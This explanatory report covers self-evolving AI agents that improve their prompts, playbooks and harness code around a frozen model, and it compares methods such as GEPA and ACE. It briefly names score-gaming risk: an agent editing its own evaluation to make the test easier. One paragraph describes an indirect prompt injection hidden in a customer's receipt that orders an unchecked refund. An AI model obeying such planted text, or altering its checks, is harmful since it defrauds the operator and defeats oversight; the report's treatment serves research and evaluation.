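# Self-evolving AI agents: how agents improve their prompts, skills and surrounding code while the model stays fixed

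## What changes in a self-evolving agent if its model does not?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training, store what it has learned. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it work through a task in many steps. The software passes the model a request, the model replies with an action (such as a database query), and the software carries out the action and returns the result, repeating until the task ends. A self-evolving agent also uses the record of its past runs to change itself, to try to improve later runs. Some self-evolving agents retrain their weights, but this report covers those that change only the text and code around the model.

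Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, write such an agent as a pair:

A = (M, H)

M is a frozen model, which means its weights do not change while the agent improves. The harness H, which many papers call the scaffold, is everything else that turns the model into an agent. Any lasting change in the agent's behaviour therefore has to come from changes to H.

### What a harness contains

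*HarnessCompass* (2026) divides the editable harness into seven types of component. Four of them are guidance for the model:

- the system prompt, i.e. the standing instructions at the top of every run;
- tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it;
- skills, which are stored procedures that the agent loads when a task calls for them;
- memory, which holds notes from earlier runs.

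The remaining parts are the code behind each tool, "middleware" that can check or alter what passes between the model and its tools, and the set-up of any sub-agents that take over parts of a task.

Other papers draw the boundary differently. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) allows edits only to the prompt, workflow hooks, a memory of lessons and the tools. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes permissions, logs and compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit on input text, but it does not allow changes to the final test that scores the agent. *HarnessBank* (2026) likewise provides for a fixed "kernel" that can hold the evaluation code. Keeping the evaluation fixed stops an agent from raising its score by making the test easier.

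A result from September 2026 gives some idea of how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. These best scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but at maximum effort the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

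OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism in July, for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model was more or less starting the game afresh each time. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the history together raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

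People built these harnesses, and no program revised them based on the model's games, so none of this is self-evolution. The gap is also a poor guide to how much evolution can add, because ARC Prize deliberately keeps the Standard harness minimal to compare models from different companies on equal terms. When Wang and colleagues ran four evolution methods on two existing coding-agent harnesses and two benchmarks, the average success rate changed by −2.2 to +6.6 percentage points.

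### The loop, on a small example

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle returns. The model belongs to an outside company, and the shop sends it requests over the internet. The shop's own harness is a short prompt with the returns policy, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that issues refunds, and a rule for passing hard cases to staff. One round of evolution, with made-up numbers, might go as follows.

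1. The agent works through 40 old return requests. Each run on one request is a rollout. A verifier, here a few lines of code that compare the agent's decision with the one staff made at the time, marks each rollout right or wrong. The agent gets 28 right.
2. The software saves a trace of each rollout: the model's reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, any errors, and the verdict.
3. An evolver, usually a language model too, reads the traces and proposes a change. In 7 of the 12 failures the agent counted the thirty-day limit from the date of the order, while the shop counts from delivery. So the evolver proposes one more sentence in the prompt. (It could just as well propose a change to the lookup tool, so that the tool returns the days since delivery and the model has nothing left to count.)
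4. The old and the new harness both run on 50 other requests. The old one gets 34 right and the new one 40.
5. A gate, which is the rule for accepting changes, compares the scores. The new sentence stays, and the next round starts from the new harness.

In the next round, the traces show the agent turning away customers with damaged goods, and the evolver proposes refunding any item a customer describes as broken. The change fixes three of the 50 test requests but breaks five others. The score falls to 38, so the gate rejects the change and the harness stays as it was.

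Gates differ in strictness. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, accept an edit to the control code only if the new agent beats the current one by more than a set margin, which they put at two percentage points, and stays within a cost limit. Real runs do produce changes worth rejecting. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a technical report on the TaoLive digital-avatar agent, describes four rounds of edits. The first raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but left a second measure, effectiveness, at 84.16. The second round brought both above 92. Rounds three and four added rules for rare cases and made one or both measures worse, so the developers went back to the version from round two. (A developer also approved each plan before the edits went in, so the "self" in self-evolving is a matter of degree.)

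Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, put the loop into two lines:

ΔH_t = e(H_(t−1), D_t)

H_t = Apply(H_(t−1), ΔH_t)

Here D_t is the evidence available at round t (the tasks, the traces and the final outputs), e is the evolver, and ΔH_t is the change it proposes. If the gate rejects the change, H_t equals H_(t−1). M has no subscript t because it is the same in every round.

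The aim of all this is a harness with the highest expected score. In a slightly simplified form of the objective that Ling and colleagues state:

H* = argmax over H of E[ U(x; M, H) ], subject to Cost(M, H) ≤ B

U is the score that the agent earns on a task x, E is the average over the tasks it will meet, and B is the budget. Nobody can compute the average over all future tasks, so in practice the methods maximise the average over a sample. When engineers train weights, they can use calculus to find the direction in which to adjust each number. They can't do this for a sentence in a prompt, so the evolver has to propose an edit without knowing whether it will help, and the gate has to test it. Wei and colleagues therefore use "self-evolution" for the process and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established.

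### How to tell whether the agent got better

Researchers need three separate sets of tasks to establish a gain. The evolver reads traces from the training tasks (the 40 requests above), and the gate compares versions on the validation tasks (the 50 above). Researchers run only the finished agent on the held-out tasks, so those tasks play no part in proposing or choosing changes.

It may seem that the validation tasks already do the job of the held-out ones, given that the evolver never reads them. But the gate uses them again and again, and if it looks at enough candidates, some will come out ahead by luck. Wei and colleagues work out how large an apparent gain has to be to rule luck out. With at most K candidates in each of T rounds, m fresh validation tasks per round, and a tolerated error probability δ, a candidate has to win by more than

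√( 2 ln(KT/δ) / m )

With five candidates a round, 20 rounds, 100 tasks and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 39 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks, it gives 12. This is a worst-case bound, and actual chance errors will usually be much smaller, but a two-point margin is far below 39. The two benchmarks that Wang and colleagues use have only 97 and 89 tasks in total, before they are split. The formula also assumes new validation tasks in every round. Ling and colleagues partly meet this assumption by drawing a different subset for each comparison, though from the same pool that supplies the training tasks.

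A model can also succeed on a task once and fail on it the next time. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wang and colleagues ran every task eight times. One of their starting agents, on a set of banking customer-service tasks, succeeded in 27.4% of attempts (an estimate of pass@1) and had a pass@8 of 54.6%. If every task had been equally hard, eight attempts would have solved about 92% of them. The tasks therefore varied widely in difficulty, and the agent failed all eight attempts on nearly half of them. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. After one method had evolved this agent, its pass@8 was a point higher but its success rate per attempt was 1.2 points lower. For a shop, pass@1 is usually the more useful measure, because success on other attempts doesn't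 help a customer whose refund went wrong.

All of these scores apply only when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads during a legitimate task, such as a line in a customer's uploaded receipt that orders a full refund without inspection. The attack success rate is the share of such attacks that achieve their aim. Benign utility is the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking it. Security researchers need both figures because an agent that refused every refund would block the receipt attack but be of no use to the shop.

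### Learning before deployment and during it

The shop could run its loop on old requests, pick the best harness and then keep it fixed, or it could continue running the loop on requests from live customers. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) calls these offline and online learning. It separates both from adaptation within a single task, where the agent revises its approach to its current task.

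The argument for continuing to evolve an agent after deployment is that its circumstances change. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that meets new products and changed company policies, which no collection of old requests could contain. But performance is harder to measure on live tasks, for two reasons. Old requests come with the decisions that staff made, while live requests have no reference answers. Every live task also eventually becomes evidence for the evolver, so no held-out set remains unless someone sets one aside. Lin and colleagues address the second problem by scoring each task under the current harness before the evolver uses it. *DarwinX* (2026) recommends a more cautious approach, which is to evolve the harness on a regularly refreshed set of practice tasks and then deploy the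 winner, with no self-modification in live use.

### Why people edit the harness and not the weights

Developers often leave the model fixed because they can't retrain it. The companies behind many of the strongest models sell access but don't release the weights, so customers can change the prompt but not the model. Wei and colleagues point out that even when the weights are available, editing the harness avoids retraining the model and storing another copy of it. A person can also read a changed prompt or piece of code, compare it line by line with the previous version, and restore the old one if the change turns out badly, which is much harder to do with a few billion altered weights. *DarwinX* adds that when only the harness changes, researchers know where a gain came from.

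Keeping the model fixed limits how much the agent can improve. *HarnessX* (2026) argues that once a small model has the right tools, information and control flow, it is limited by its ability to use them, and that no edit to the harness can supply reasoning ability the model lacks. Lin and colleagues measured something close to this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The weak model Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 points from an evolved harness, and the larger Qwen3-235B gained 19.3. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the group, gained only 2.6, probably because it had less room to improve. Part of the weak model's problem was that it loaded the relevant parts of the harness only about 25% of the time, against roughly 96% for strong models. When it did load them, it tended to drift away from the instructions as the task went on.

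Harness edits may also be less durable than changes to the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes weight changes as slower but more stable, with benefits across many kinds of task, and harness changes as quicker, easier to undo and more dependent on context. It is also unclear how much of an evolved harness remains useful after a switch to a newer model, which *DarwinX* does not measure. If little does, developers would have to run the whole loop again at every model release.

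### Where the idea came from

Much of the pattern comes from two 2023 papers. In *Self-Refine*, one model drafts, criticises and revises its own output, using three prompts and no training. *Reflexion* starts from outside feedback, which can be as brief as "failed". The model turns this feedback into a short written reflection and uses it in the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, by 22 percentage points over a strong baseline. Neither method quite meets the definition Wei and colleagues now use, which requires changes that persist into later runs and a mechanism that keeps making them, because Self-Refine improves a single output and Reflexion's notes serve repeated attempts. Later researchers made the changes permanent and applied them to different parts of the harness. Prompt evolution rewrites the instructions, playbooks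 collect lessons in a structured list, skill libraries store procedures, design search looks for a better overall agent structure, and harness-code search edits the program that runs the agent.

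## How does an agent rewrite its own prompts from feedback?

Prompts were the first part of the harness that researchers learned to improve automatically. Editing a prompt changes only its wording, so a bad edit may lower the score but won't crash the program. All the methods below propose new prompts and test them. They differ mainly in what information they give the model that proposes the prompts. Early methods gave it little more than scores, while later ones also tell it what went wrong.

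### From scores to written criticism

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer, 2022) shows a language model a few solved examples of a task and asks what instruction would lead to those answers. It scores each suggestion on the task and keeps the best. OPRO (Optimization by Prompting, 2023) also shows the model earlier instructions with their scores, so that it can build on the better ones. Promptbreeder (2023) mutates a population of prompts and keeps those that score well. It also evolves the instructions for making the mutations. All three use a numerical score as feedback. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) notes about APE that such a score doesn't show why one candidate did better than another.

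DSPy (2023) is a programming framework for systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. It runs the system on training tasks and puts the successful runs in the prompts as worked examples. Its optimiser MIPROv2 (2024) searches over instructions and examples together. In its "heavy" setting, which later papers often use as a baseline, it drafts 18 candidate instructions and collects 18 sets of examples. Like APE, MIPROv2 learns from scores, but it chooses more carefully what to test, using Bayesian optimisation to predict from the scores so far which combination to try next.

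In TextGrad (2024), a model writes a criticism of the system's output. TextGrad passes this criticism back through the steps that produced the output, so that each step's prompt gets its own suggestions. The name refers to gradients, which show how to adjust a model's weights during training.

### How GEPA works

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with an evolving pool of prompts. The method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, improves systems made of one or more modules, each a call to the model with its own prompt. One of the systems it was tested on answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia articles. This system searches with the question itself, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query, summarises again, and answers.

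1. The candidate pool starts with a single entry, the system with its seed prompts. GEPA runs it on every validation task and records each score separately.
2. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool, by a rule explained below, and one module of that candidate. The modules take turns.
3. The candidate runs on a minibatch of three training tasks. A feedback function returns a score for each rollout and some text. For HotpotQA, the text lists the relevant articles that the system has still not found at each stage.
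4. A language model reads the module's current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new prompt. Its instructions tell it to work out what the task is, to write down any specialised facts that might not be available next time, and to include any strategy that would work on other tasks.
5. The system runs on the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA throws the prompt away, having spent only six rollouts on it.
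6. If the score does rise, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on all the validation tasks (300 of them for HotpotQA).
7. When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation tasks.

Steps 5 and 6 determine whether an edit is kept. The test in step 5 uses little of the budget but is weak, since an edit can pass just because the model happened to get one more task right. The test in step 6 is much more reliable and uses most of the budget.

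GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor, and have changed different modules. If one has a new prompt for the query writer and the other has a new prompt for the summariser, the merged system uses both. Merging swaps whole prompts rather than blending their text, so it has no effect on a system with only one module. Agrawal and colleagues used single-module systems for their two maths benchmarks, where scores were identical with and without merging.

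### Which prompt to improve next

Suppose the pool holds three prompts, which have these scores on four validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A greedy rule would always revise B, because B has the best average score. It would never build on C, the only prompt that solves task 4, so the instructions in C that make this possible would be lost.

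GEPA instead finds the prompts with the best score on each task. These are A and B on tasks 1 and 2, B on task 3, and C on task 4. It then drops every dominated prompt. One prompt dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one, so B dominates A. The remaining prompts, B and C, form the Pareto frontier that GEPA is partly named after. GEPA samples a prompt from this frontier with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score. B has the best score on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4.

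There is little reason to work on A when B already solves everything that A solves. But A shares the lead on two tasks, so if GEPA had not dropped it, the counts would have been 2, 3 and 1, and GEPA would have picked A a third of the time.

The drawback of the Pareto rule is that, in this example, a quarter of the effort goes into a prompt that fails three tasks out of four, and improving its descendants means rediscovering instructions that B already contains. To test whether the rule helps overall, Agrawal and colleagues changed only GEPA's selection rule and ran each version on four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B. The Pareto rule beat the seed prompts by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the greedy rule and 5.1 for a rule that keeps the four best prompts. On IFBench, which tests following precise instructions about the form of an answer, the greedy run ended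 6.5 points below the seed prompt.

### What a prompt turns into

The seed prompt for the second search in the HotpotQA system was one line, which told the model to produce a query from the question and the first summary. After GEPA had evolved it for the model GPT-4.1 mini, it filled most of a page. In paraphrase, it told the model:

- The first search used the question as it stood. Your query has to find the documents that it missed.
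- Don't reword the question or ask for facts that the summary already contains.
- The missing document is often about something broader that the summary mentions in passing. Work out what that is and name it in the query.
- For example, if the summary gives the population of one small parish and the question is about the whole region, search for the region. If it describes a song and the question is about the album, look for the album.

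Most of this is general advice about a two-step search that someone could have written after watching the system fail a few times.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a whole GEPA run on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved the problems, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the prompts. The one-line seed prompt had a validation score of 85.9 (a composite of correctness, format and reliability). The first rewrite added instructions to output only the final answer in a box and to give exact values instead of decimals, and it scored 86.8. A rewrite of that prompt added instructions for writing multiple-choice answers and some reminders about particular areas of maths. It scored 91.9, and GEPA eventually returned it. Two other proposals failed on the minibatch. One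 more passed and scored 91.2, and it stayed on the frontier because it did better on some tasks.

### How much GEPA gained

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks:

- HotpotQA;
- HoVer, where the system has to find the articles needed to check a claim;
- IFBench;
- PUPA, where it has to get help from an outside model without leaking private details;
- the maths sets AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math.

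These are the average scores on held-out tasks:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times and its weights are adjusted to make the better attempts more likely. Here, GRPO used groups of 12 attempts and 24,000 rollouts on each benchmark. GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and did better on five of the six benchmarks, by 19 points on HotpotQA. On AIME-2025, GEPA scored 32 and GRPO scored 38.

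The claim that GEPA used "up to 35 times fewer" rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The full run took 3,593, because there was no way to tell at that point that further search wouldn't find a better prompt. Across the six benchmarks, full runs took between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, which is 3 to 13 times fewer than GRPO. Both methods also achieved the least on IFBench, where GEPA ended 1.7 points above the seed prompt and GRPO 1 point below it.

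The comparison is also better evidence of how fast each method improves than of how far it can go. Agrawal and colleagues mention that other researchers run GRPO for up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap. Their GRPO runs also trained only a small set of added weights, which could have weakened the comparison, but they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a shorter version of the HoVer system.

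GEPA's margin over MIPROv2 is given as "over 10%" in the abstract, but it is about 7 points for both models in the averages above and exceeds 10 only on individual benchmarks. This is still a large margin for methods with nearly the same number of rollouts. TextGrad received the same written feedback as GEPA, except for separate feedback on each module, which its software couldn't handle, and it scored only half a point higher than MIPROv2. So written feedback alone probably doesn't explain GEPA's lead, and the selection rule seems to matter a great deal.

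Merging helped GPT-4.1 mini but hurt Qwen3 8B, whose IFBench score fell from 38.6 to 28.2. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they merged too early, before the two lines of prompts had accumulated different lessons. There is some evidence that evolved prompts remain useful when the model changes. GPT-4.1 mini gained 9 points from prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B, compared with 12 from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 mini itself.

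### Why words can carry more than a score

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, so a minibatch of three rollouts gives a score-only optimiser at most three bits. The HotpotQA feedback function returns text that can name the article the second search missed. That name may be enough for the reflecting model to detect that its queries only reword the question. Graders often produce such text and then discard it. When a program fails to compile, for example, the error message explains the problem, but the grader records only a zero.

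Agrawal and colleagues pushed this furthest with code for an AMD chip. They had GPT-4o write small programs called kernels, and their feedback function used each compiler error to look up the relevant pages of the technical manual. The average utilisation of the chip's vector units rose from 4.3% to 30.5%, while MIPROv2 with access to the manuals reached 19.0%. (GEPA was tuning its prompts on the same kernels that it was scored on. This is reasonable if the kernels are what you want, but it isn't a held-out result.)

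Lu, Ossowski and colleagues (2026) measured the value of the text more directly with *HERO*, their prompt optimiser for tasks where the model writes database queries or Python code. HERO shows the reflecting model examples of programs that worked and programs that failed. When they removed the examples and left only the validation signal, success on the database benchmark BIRD-SQL fell from 63.6% to 59.2%, no better than the seed prompt's 59.4%. On BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark, scores alone preserved a little under half of the gain. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend GEPA's search from prompts to code and other text in *optimize_anything*. They report that diagnostic text made the search converge four to six times faster than scores alone.

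Textual feedback doesn't always help. The trace records what happened, but the reflecting model has to infer the cause, and Vassilyev and colleagues point out that its diagnosis can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways that a real gradient can't. Even a correct diagnosis helps little if changing the prompt can't fix the problem. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) separates failures of "protocol", which a better prompt can address, from limits of knowledge, which it can't. Its structured prompt search produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy on frontier reasoning models. But GEPA, which can write prompts in any form, did gain 0.14 on a financial-analysis task with gpt-6, so a better prompt could still help there.

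A third difficulty comes from the mix of tasks. *p1* (2026) argues that different questions often work best with different prompts, and these differences cancel out when an optimiser averages over many questions, so good and bad prompts get almost the same score. The problem is worst in mathematics, where an instruction that helps with one problem can hurt on another. Instruction-following tasks are more alike, so a good prompt tends to help with many of them.

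GEPA did well on MATH-500 despite the variety of its problems, but the lessons it learned with DeepSeek were mostly about how to write down the answer, and these apply to every problem in the set. Giummarra and colleagues attribute the DeepSeek gain mainly to getting answers into the form the grader accepts. For their second model, Qwen3.8-27B, they found a gain in correctness that they couldn't attribute to failed or unfinished calls.

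### What happened when others tried it

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA with their two models, DeepSeek and Qwen, on two benchmarks. They ran the whole procedure twice for Qwen, and the figures here come from the second run, which they treat as the main one. On 250 held-out MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On 500 HotpotQA questions, neither model improved. DeepSeek's score fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points, and for Qwen, GEPA found nothing better than the seed prompt and returned it unchanged.

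HotpotQA was one of GEPA's best results in 2025, but I don't think this should count as a failed replication, because the two tests were quite different.

In the original experiment, the system had to search Wikipedia, and much of what GEPA learned was how to write the second query. Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs, including the two it needed, so it didn't have to write a query. Their models also scored about 82 with a one-line prompt before optimization.

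The size of any reported gain depends heavily on the starting prompt. *ESPO* (2026) starts several optimisers from a deliberately weak prompt that scores 31.1% on average over seven datasets, and GEPA raises this to 70.9%. In a pilot by Giummarra and colleagues, by contrast, GEPA did not improve a prompt that a person had already tuned. Their main study used one-line starting prompts to leave the optimisers more room for improvement. Still, GEPA's MATH-500 prompts scored about 3.6 points higher than the team's hand-written ones.

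Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, asks whether GEPA needs to read traces. His control method, like APE, shows a model some randomly chosen examples, asks for prompts, tests them and keeps the best, without reflection or evolution. With GPT-4.1 mini on GEPA's six benchmarks, it matched GEPA's average of about 61% with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while the simple method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. On HoVer, it needed a much larger budget after a weak first run with a small one. The results suggest that proposing and testing prompts account for much of the gain on some tasks, but they come from a single seed and unequal budgets, so they don't establish that reflection is useless.

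GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 was also smaller in at least one later test. Lu and colleagues gave both methods roughly equal numbers of rollouts on four code-writing benchmarks, using GPT-5 and three seeds. On average, GEPA improved on the starting prompt by 4.4 points and MIPROv2 by 3.9. HERO gained 7.6 points, but Lu and colleagues designed it and ran the comparison themselves.

### Prompts that learn too much

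GEPA's instructions ask the reflecting model to write down specialised facts from the examples it reads. This is useful if the facts apply to later tasks, but it also invites the model to memorise. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first phase of tasks and 195 after a second, mostly as named lessons about particular tasks. Some of the details appeared to come straight from the first phase, which fits the negative transfer that the study found, where lessons from earlier tasks hurt performance on later ones. (Other researchers make the opposite charge, that optimised prompts become too brief.)

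Longer prompts also cost more to run. On MATH-500, Qwen answered about 31% faster with the evolved prompt because it wrote less. But it had to read the long prompt each time, so each answer used 63% more tokens (the word fragments companies usually charge for) in total.

A new rule can also break tasks that used to work. Lu and colleagues counted how many tasks each accepted edit fixed and how many it broke. On BIRD-SQL, GEPA fixed about three tasks for every two it broke, while HERO fixed three for every one. HERO gives the reflecting model examples of successes as well as failures, to show what the edit should preserve. It also compares the old and new prompts on the same tasks, and accepts a change only if the fixes outnumber the breakages by a set margin.

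Some accepted edits are simply lucky. The bound in the previous section gave the worst case, and Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for how much luck to expect in practice. If k candidates are all really as good as the seed, the best of them will appear to gain about

(σ / √n) × √( 2 ln k )

Here n is the number of validation tasks and σ is how much the difference between the two prompts' scores varies from task to task. In the DeepSeek run on HotpotQA, σ was 18.1 points, n was 100 and k was 9, so the formula gives 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points on the validation tasks and lost 0.8 on the held-out ones. On MATH-500, the formula gives 3.4 points, and the prompt gained 6.0 points on the validation problems and 4.4 on the held-out ones.

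More validation tasks would reduce the luck, but GEPA already uses most of its rollouts on validation. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) lets a prompt produce descendants as soon as it has passed the small test, without waiting for full validation, so many lines of descent can grow in parallel. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the method stops generating new ones and fully validates 20, compared with 30 for GEPA in the paper's tests. The paper tries two ways of choosing the 20, one of which is almost entirely random. At least one of the two did better than GEPA in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, but neither was consistently better than the other.

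## How does an agent accumulate lessons without losing them?

A prompt optimiser such as GEPA rewrites the whole prompt at every step. This works for a page of instructions, but an agent that learns from hundreds of tasks collects far more text, and each rewrite can lose some of it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such loss on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps such as those for payments, music and email. After 60 steps, the agent's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model that maintained the notes cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the same agent scored with no notes.

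Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. One case doesn't show how often it happens, but here it happened because of how the agent kept its notes.

### What goes wrong when a model rewrites its notes

The agent was using a method that Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025). For each task x_i and current notes M_i, the method does two things:

y_i = Gen(x_i, M_i)

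M_(i+1) = Cur(M_i, x_i, y_i)

Gen is a model that reads the notes and answers the task. Cur, usually the same model with different instructions, judges the answer without being told whether it was right, then writes a new version of the notes.

Cur's output replaces the old notes, so anything it leaves out is lost. Suzgun and colleagues had already seen models write a placeholder saying that the previous content was preserved, instead of copying it out. The placeholder then replaced that content. Smaller losses also add up. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a particular lesson, that lesson has a 55% chance of surviving 60 rewrites.

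Dynamic Cheatsheet does best when one short lesson is enough. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short program that tries every combination and saved it in its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME maths exam, Claude went from 7 correct answers to 15. It got 11 with the same instructions and an empty cheatsheet, so the notes account for about half of the gain.

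Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower kind of loss, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation drifts towards short, generic prompts. In one case they cite, optimisers working on prompts for software test generation kept producing near-identical instructions to create unit tests checking that methods behave as expected. A model hardly needs that instruction, and the prompts lack the details that would have helped.

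They count GEPA among the methods with this bias, but the prompt it produced on AppWorld, which they print in full, isn't especially short. It has separate advice for splitting bills, sorting files, making playlists and three other kinds of task. Some of this advice, such as putting files from March in a folder called Rome, is right for only one task. That looks more like the memorising GEPA showed on Terminal-Bench than like brevity.

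### How ACE adds one lesson at a time

ACE, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, keeps its notes as a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and two counters for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. A model plays three roles. The Generator attempts the task, the Reflector works out what went wrong or right, and the Curator writes new entries. The prompts for these roles include an example that shows how an entry comes about:

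1. The task is to find how much money the user has sent to roommates since 1 January. The Generator searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities". It gets a total of 79, and the right answer is 1,068.
2. The Reflector reads the trace, the error and, when they are available, the test results and a correct solution. It concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the phone's contacts. The Reflector can revise its diagnosis over several rounds (five at most in the main experiments).
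3. The Curator compares this diagnosis with the playbook and writes down only what is missing. Here, it asks for a new entry under "strategies and hard rules", which tells the agent always to identify people from the phone's contacts and never from transaction descriptions.
4. Ordinary code gives the entry an identifier and adds it to the playbook. No model rewrites the other entries, so none of them can disappear at this step.

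Suppose the next task is to ask the roommates for their share of a bill. The agent follows the new entry and succeeds, so the Reflector tags it as helpful and the code adds one to its "helpful" counter. In a later task, the contacts still list someone who has moved out, and the entry leads to a wrong payment request. Its "harmful" counter goes up, and the Curator adds an entry about checking that the person has the same home address.

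The old entry keeps its wording because the Curator can only add entries under the published prompts. Cleanup is a separate step that can run after every update or only when the playbook gets too long. Software converts each entry to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then compares the embeddings to find and merge near-duplicates. It can also remove entries with a bad record.

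Unlike GEPA, ACE adds entries to its playbook without first testing whether they raise the score. Evidence about an entry comes later, from the counters, and is fairly weak because the Reflector judges whether the entry helped without comparing against a run that leaves it out.

### What ACE gained

These are the AppWorld results with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles. "Before" means the method learned from training tasks. "During" means it learned from the test tasks as it went, with each task scored before the agent could learn from it. "Answers" shows whether the method had access to correct solutions while learning.

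| Method | Learns | Answers | Test-normal | Test-challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with no playbook | – | – | 63.7 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | before | yes | 64.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| GEPA | before | yes | 64.9 | 46.0 | 46.4 |
| ACE | before | yes | 76.2 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| ACE | before | no | 75.0 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | during | no | 65.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
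| ACE | during | no | 67.9 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| ACE | both | no | 69.6 | 66.0 | 59.5 |

The two test columns give the percentage of tasks completed. The average also includes a stricter measure on each split, which counts a group of related tasks only if the agent completes all of them.

ACE finished 13 points ahead of GEPA. Its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is less clear. In the paper's main comparison, ACE scored 59.5 and led by 7.6 points, but the ablations show that its playbook already contained lessons from the training tasks. When both methods started without any lessons, ACE led by 4.2 points.

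Gains were also smaller with other models. ACE added about 6 points to the AppWorld average with GPT-OSS-120B and about 6 points on the test-normal split with GPT-5.1. It still beat GEPA by 3 to 4 points with both models.

In finance, Zhang and colleagues used FiNER, where the model assigns items in company filings to 139 categories, and Formula, which asks for calculations. DeepSeek started at 70.7% and 67.5%. GEPA raised these scores to 73.5% and 71.5%, and ACE raised them to 78.3% and 85.5%. On medical diagnosis, ACE raised the score from 75.2% to 90.2%, while GEPA reached only 76.4%, a gap about as large as on Formula. On database queries, ACE and GEPA scored almost the same (52.9% and 52.2%).

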